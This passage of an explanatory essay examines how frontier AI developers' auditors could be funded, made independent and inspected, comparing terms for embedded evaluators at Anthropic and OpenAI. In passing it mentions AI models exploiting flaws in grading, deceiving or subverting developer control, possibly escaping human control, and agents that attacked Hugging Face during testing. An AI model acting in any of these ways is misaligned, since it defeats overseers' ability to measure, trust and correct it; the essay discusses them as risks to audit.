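- Independent technicians returned to some of the plants and repeated about 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just under the limit.

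Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

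The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. It also depended on a numerical limit for particulates, set by the regulator, and on measurements that a second technician could repeat with the same instrument to tell whether the first had lied. AI auditors often lack an equivalent. A second team could re-check Model M's score on the 200 tasks in much the same way, but a judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer would be far harder to re-check, since two honest experts could disagree.

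Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. If only three could audit Model M, the developer would have a one in three chance of getting last year's auditor again, and all three would probably know the developer's staff.

### Where the money could come from

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards.

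Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other Anthropic customer. With about $70 billion in annual revenue, it could easily survive losing Anthropic's fees. But a harsh report might embarrass Accenture too, because it has committed so heavily to Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that money from a shared pool or a government would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

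A pool would not have to be expensive. As an illustration, suppose ten developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion. A levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year, enough for a $5 million audit of each. But someone has to collect the levy and choose the auditors. If the developers ran the pool themselves, they could still agree to choose lenient ones.

Donations avoid the fee problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for several years of deep audits at one company, but not at every frontier developer. Donors can also have interests. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company among the early funders of AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads. The company is an insurer that writes standards for AI and would benefit if auditors checked compliance with them.

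Insurers, investors and large customers might eventually pay for audits or insist on them, as Brundage told Kahn. These groups lose money if a report is wrong, so they have reason to want an accurate one. However, they would mainly pay to investigate the risks they bear. An insurer whose policy excludes catastrophes has little reason to find out whether Model M could cause one.

### Who inspects the auditors?

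Financial auditors in the United States have the same conflict of interest, because the listed companies they audit choose and pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept this arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects.

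The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of the firm's finished audits, mostly those with a high risk of error and a few at random. They read the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The PCAOB publishes these findings without naming the clients. It publishes criticisms of the firm's general quality controls only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems after a year. It can also fine or ban auditors.

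In the 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures don't describe audits in general. A failed inspection means that the auditor didn't have enough evidence to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that they were wrong. Still, auditing is an old profession with detailed rules, and its largest firms fell short in a fifth of the audits inspected, so new AI auditors will probably do worse.

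Inspection seems to improve audits. Some governments used to block the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls.

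The inspector also needs protection from the industry. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and got from them the secret list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Some of its partners then revised the working papers for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal exams.

An AI inspector could work similarly. It might pick the audit of Model M, take some of the failures that the auditor had regraded, and grade them a third time. At first, the inspector could examine every audit because there would be so few. But the PCAOB has a legal right to see the working papers. Without such a right, an AI inspector would have to ask each developer for permission, and the developer might redact the same evidence again.

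Accreditation is formal recognition, given before an audit, that an auditor is competent for a defined kind of work. The accreditor first examines the auditor's staff, methods and independence. Verifiers in the EU's carbon market must be accredited before they can check a power station's emissions. For AI, an accreditor could give each applicant a small model that hides a known dangerous ability. Applicants who failed to find the ability would not qualify. This would test skill more directly than degrees or years of experience do, although the accreditor would have to keep changing the model.

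### What auditors say about the White House accord

Under the White House accord, companies are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the accord requires neither accreditation nor inspection. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different checks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work.

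Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly.

Both firms stand to gain. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Anyone can confirm the criticism itself by reading the two-page accord, which has no such rules. The commercial interest matters more for the details of the remedy. If a rule recognised only the accreditation that security auditors already hold, it could exclude METR, which has done more of this work than almost anyone, and admit firms that have never tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

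### Four candidates

**Specialist non-profits** such as METR and Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, know the most about how these models fail. They can recognise a broken test or a model that is exploiting flaws in how it is graded. METR's questions have led Anthropic to correct one of its reports.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also says that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

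This is a fair account of the risk, but strict rules would make auditors hard to find. The field is small, and most people who can assess a frontier model have worked at an AI company, applied for a job at one or lived with someone who works at one. Kahn notes that the companies also lure such people away with large salaries. METR could reasonably keep staff with close personal ties off a particular review, but excluding everyone with any tie would leave almost nobody to do the work.

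**Accounting and security firms** have the opposite strengths. They have thousands of staff, established rules on independence, internal reviewers and experience of telling large clients things they don't want to hear. They are good at questions that don't require knowledge of AI, such as whether a committee approved a release. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

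However, these firms know less about AI and often sell other services to the companies they audit. The usual rules did not stop Wirecard's auditor from approving false accounts. Brundage suggested to Kahn that teams could mix people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety non-profit and a university. This would add expertise, but one member's conflict of interest could still affect the whole team's report.

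**Government institutes** don't need a developer's fees. They can read classified information about biological or cyber threats, which Model M's auditor would need to judge the 20% threshold. A government can also give its inspectors a legal right of entry. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test models, but mostly rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

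An institute that is independent of the company can still be subject to political pressure. A new government can cut its budget or change its purpose, and a country that hopes to lead in AI may not want its institute to criticise its most successful company. Government salaries are also much lower than those at AI companies.

The fourth candidate is **an industry standards body**. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks about one. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the companies were already talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September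 for coordination on testing and auditing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could start quickly, use AI companies' expertise and update its tests more often than a legislature could. It could also supply the shared criteria that Illinois's auditors will lack.

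The companies might write easy rules for themselves, or rules that only large companies could afford to follow. This is less of a risk with FINRA because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and because a government agency, the SEC, must approve most of its rules. If Meta could stay out of an AI version, the members would have a reason to keep the rules light.

A standards body could write the criteria and leave the audits to non-profits and audit firms working together. Government institutes could handle the classified questions and inspect the auditors. I think this division is more promising than giving the whole job to any one of the four, because each would do the part where its conflicts of interest matter least. A government would still need to approve the criteria, since otherwise the developers would again be setting the criteria for their own audits.

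### The fight over what evaluators may publish

Even a well-paid and independent auditor is of limited use to the public if the company can stop it from publishing. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

That month, more than 100 experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter. The evaluators would review the AI systems, any incidents of real-world harm, and how companies train, deploy and oversee their models and run their safeguards. David Duvenaud, a signatory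 who used to lead an alignment-testing team at Anthropic, added that evaluators need deep access, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

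Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

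Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because a firm that has never audited a frontier developer is the most likely to need Anthropic's goodwill, and readers have no track record by which to judge it. To correct a new firm's technical mistakes, Anthropic could comment on a draft without having the power to approve the final version.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could help a rival without copying a file. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But there are so few evaluators that banning them from working at two companies at once might leave each company with its own evaluator, and nobody could compare the companies. METR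 could produce its *Frontier Risk Report* only because four companies gave it access in the same period, and METR let each company approve which of its non-public information the report disclosed.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and had started talks with others, including Hugging Face. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says they should not own shares in the company they assess.

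*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

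This clearly improves on the terms of METR's assessment of research speed, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But outsiders can't yet tell how narrow the new categories are in practice, and details of model architecture could include some of the most important evidence about what a model will be able to do next.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cool-off periods and a disclosure period before publication.

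The table compares the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to the company's own risk teams | No veto; redactions in fixed categories, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved employees | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
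| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | OpenAI's general protocols |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Redactions; nothing about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

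OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are more informative because both organisations published an account of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work as an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

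Suppose an engineer at Model M's developer told an embedded evaluator that the team had run the 200 tasks twice and reported only the lower score. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator couldn't publish that remark. It could search the logs for the second run, or ask the developer to confirm it and, if the developer declined, report the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip while still letting the evaluator disclose a refusal, but readers would then learn only that the developer had refused to confirm something.

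Transluce will start its six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for Transluce's time, and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

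Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If Model M's developer had the same terms, an evaluator could find that the unreleased M-2 solved 70 of the 200 tasks but not be allowed to tell the public. The board committee would know, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company.

Goodfire's work is useful but hardly an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

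### Do these terms keep OpenAI's promise?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the November programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

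OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be accurate. METR will be able to study versions of a model from the middle of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which few outsiders have done. But employees usually find out about problems by overhearing them, whereas an evaluator with a fixed list of documents and contacts can only look where the company expects problems. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

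### Depth of access against independence

The case for embedding evaluators is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a check just before release could not have prevented the attack. Many risks also depend on company routines that an outsider with an API can't see, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about timing.

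Embedding evaluators in a company makes them less independent of it. They use the company's laptops, eat lunch with its staff and may hope to work there one day. The company can usually end the arrangement, and no law prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from doing so.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison supports giving auditors deep access, but the law doesn't let a bank dismiss its examiners. Even that legal protection did not make examiners fully independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and led by David Beim of Columbia University found that the Bank's staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

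*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection that applies even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured safety claims that someone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If a few people reach a judgement from secret evidence, nobody else can learn from it or find any mistakes, and the field can't develop the standards that auditors need.

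This objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. Other experts could check an auditor's method for Model M's score without seeing the logs, because the method is mostly counting. They could not check METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models this way, because it relies partly on judgement and hidden evidence. Companies should have to publish more of their evidence when the science behind a claim is less settled.

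Much of the conflict between access and independence comes from the contract, not from the access itself. A law or binding agreement could let an evaluator work inside a company for years while barring the company from choosing the evaluator's staff, approving its reports or dismissing it at will. Evaluators could still grow friendly with the people they see every day, so they would need to rotate between companies, which a ban on moving between competitors would make difficult. The Gujarat experiment suggests also having outsiders who have never worked at the company repeat a random sample of the embedded team's checks.

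Until then, readers should give more weight to an embedded evaluator's criticism than to its praise, because the evaluator risks its access only when it publishes an unfavourable finding.
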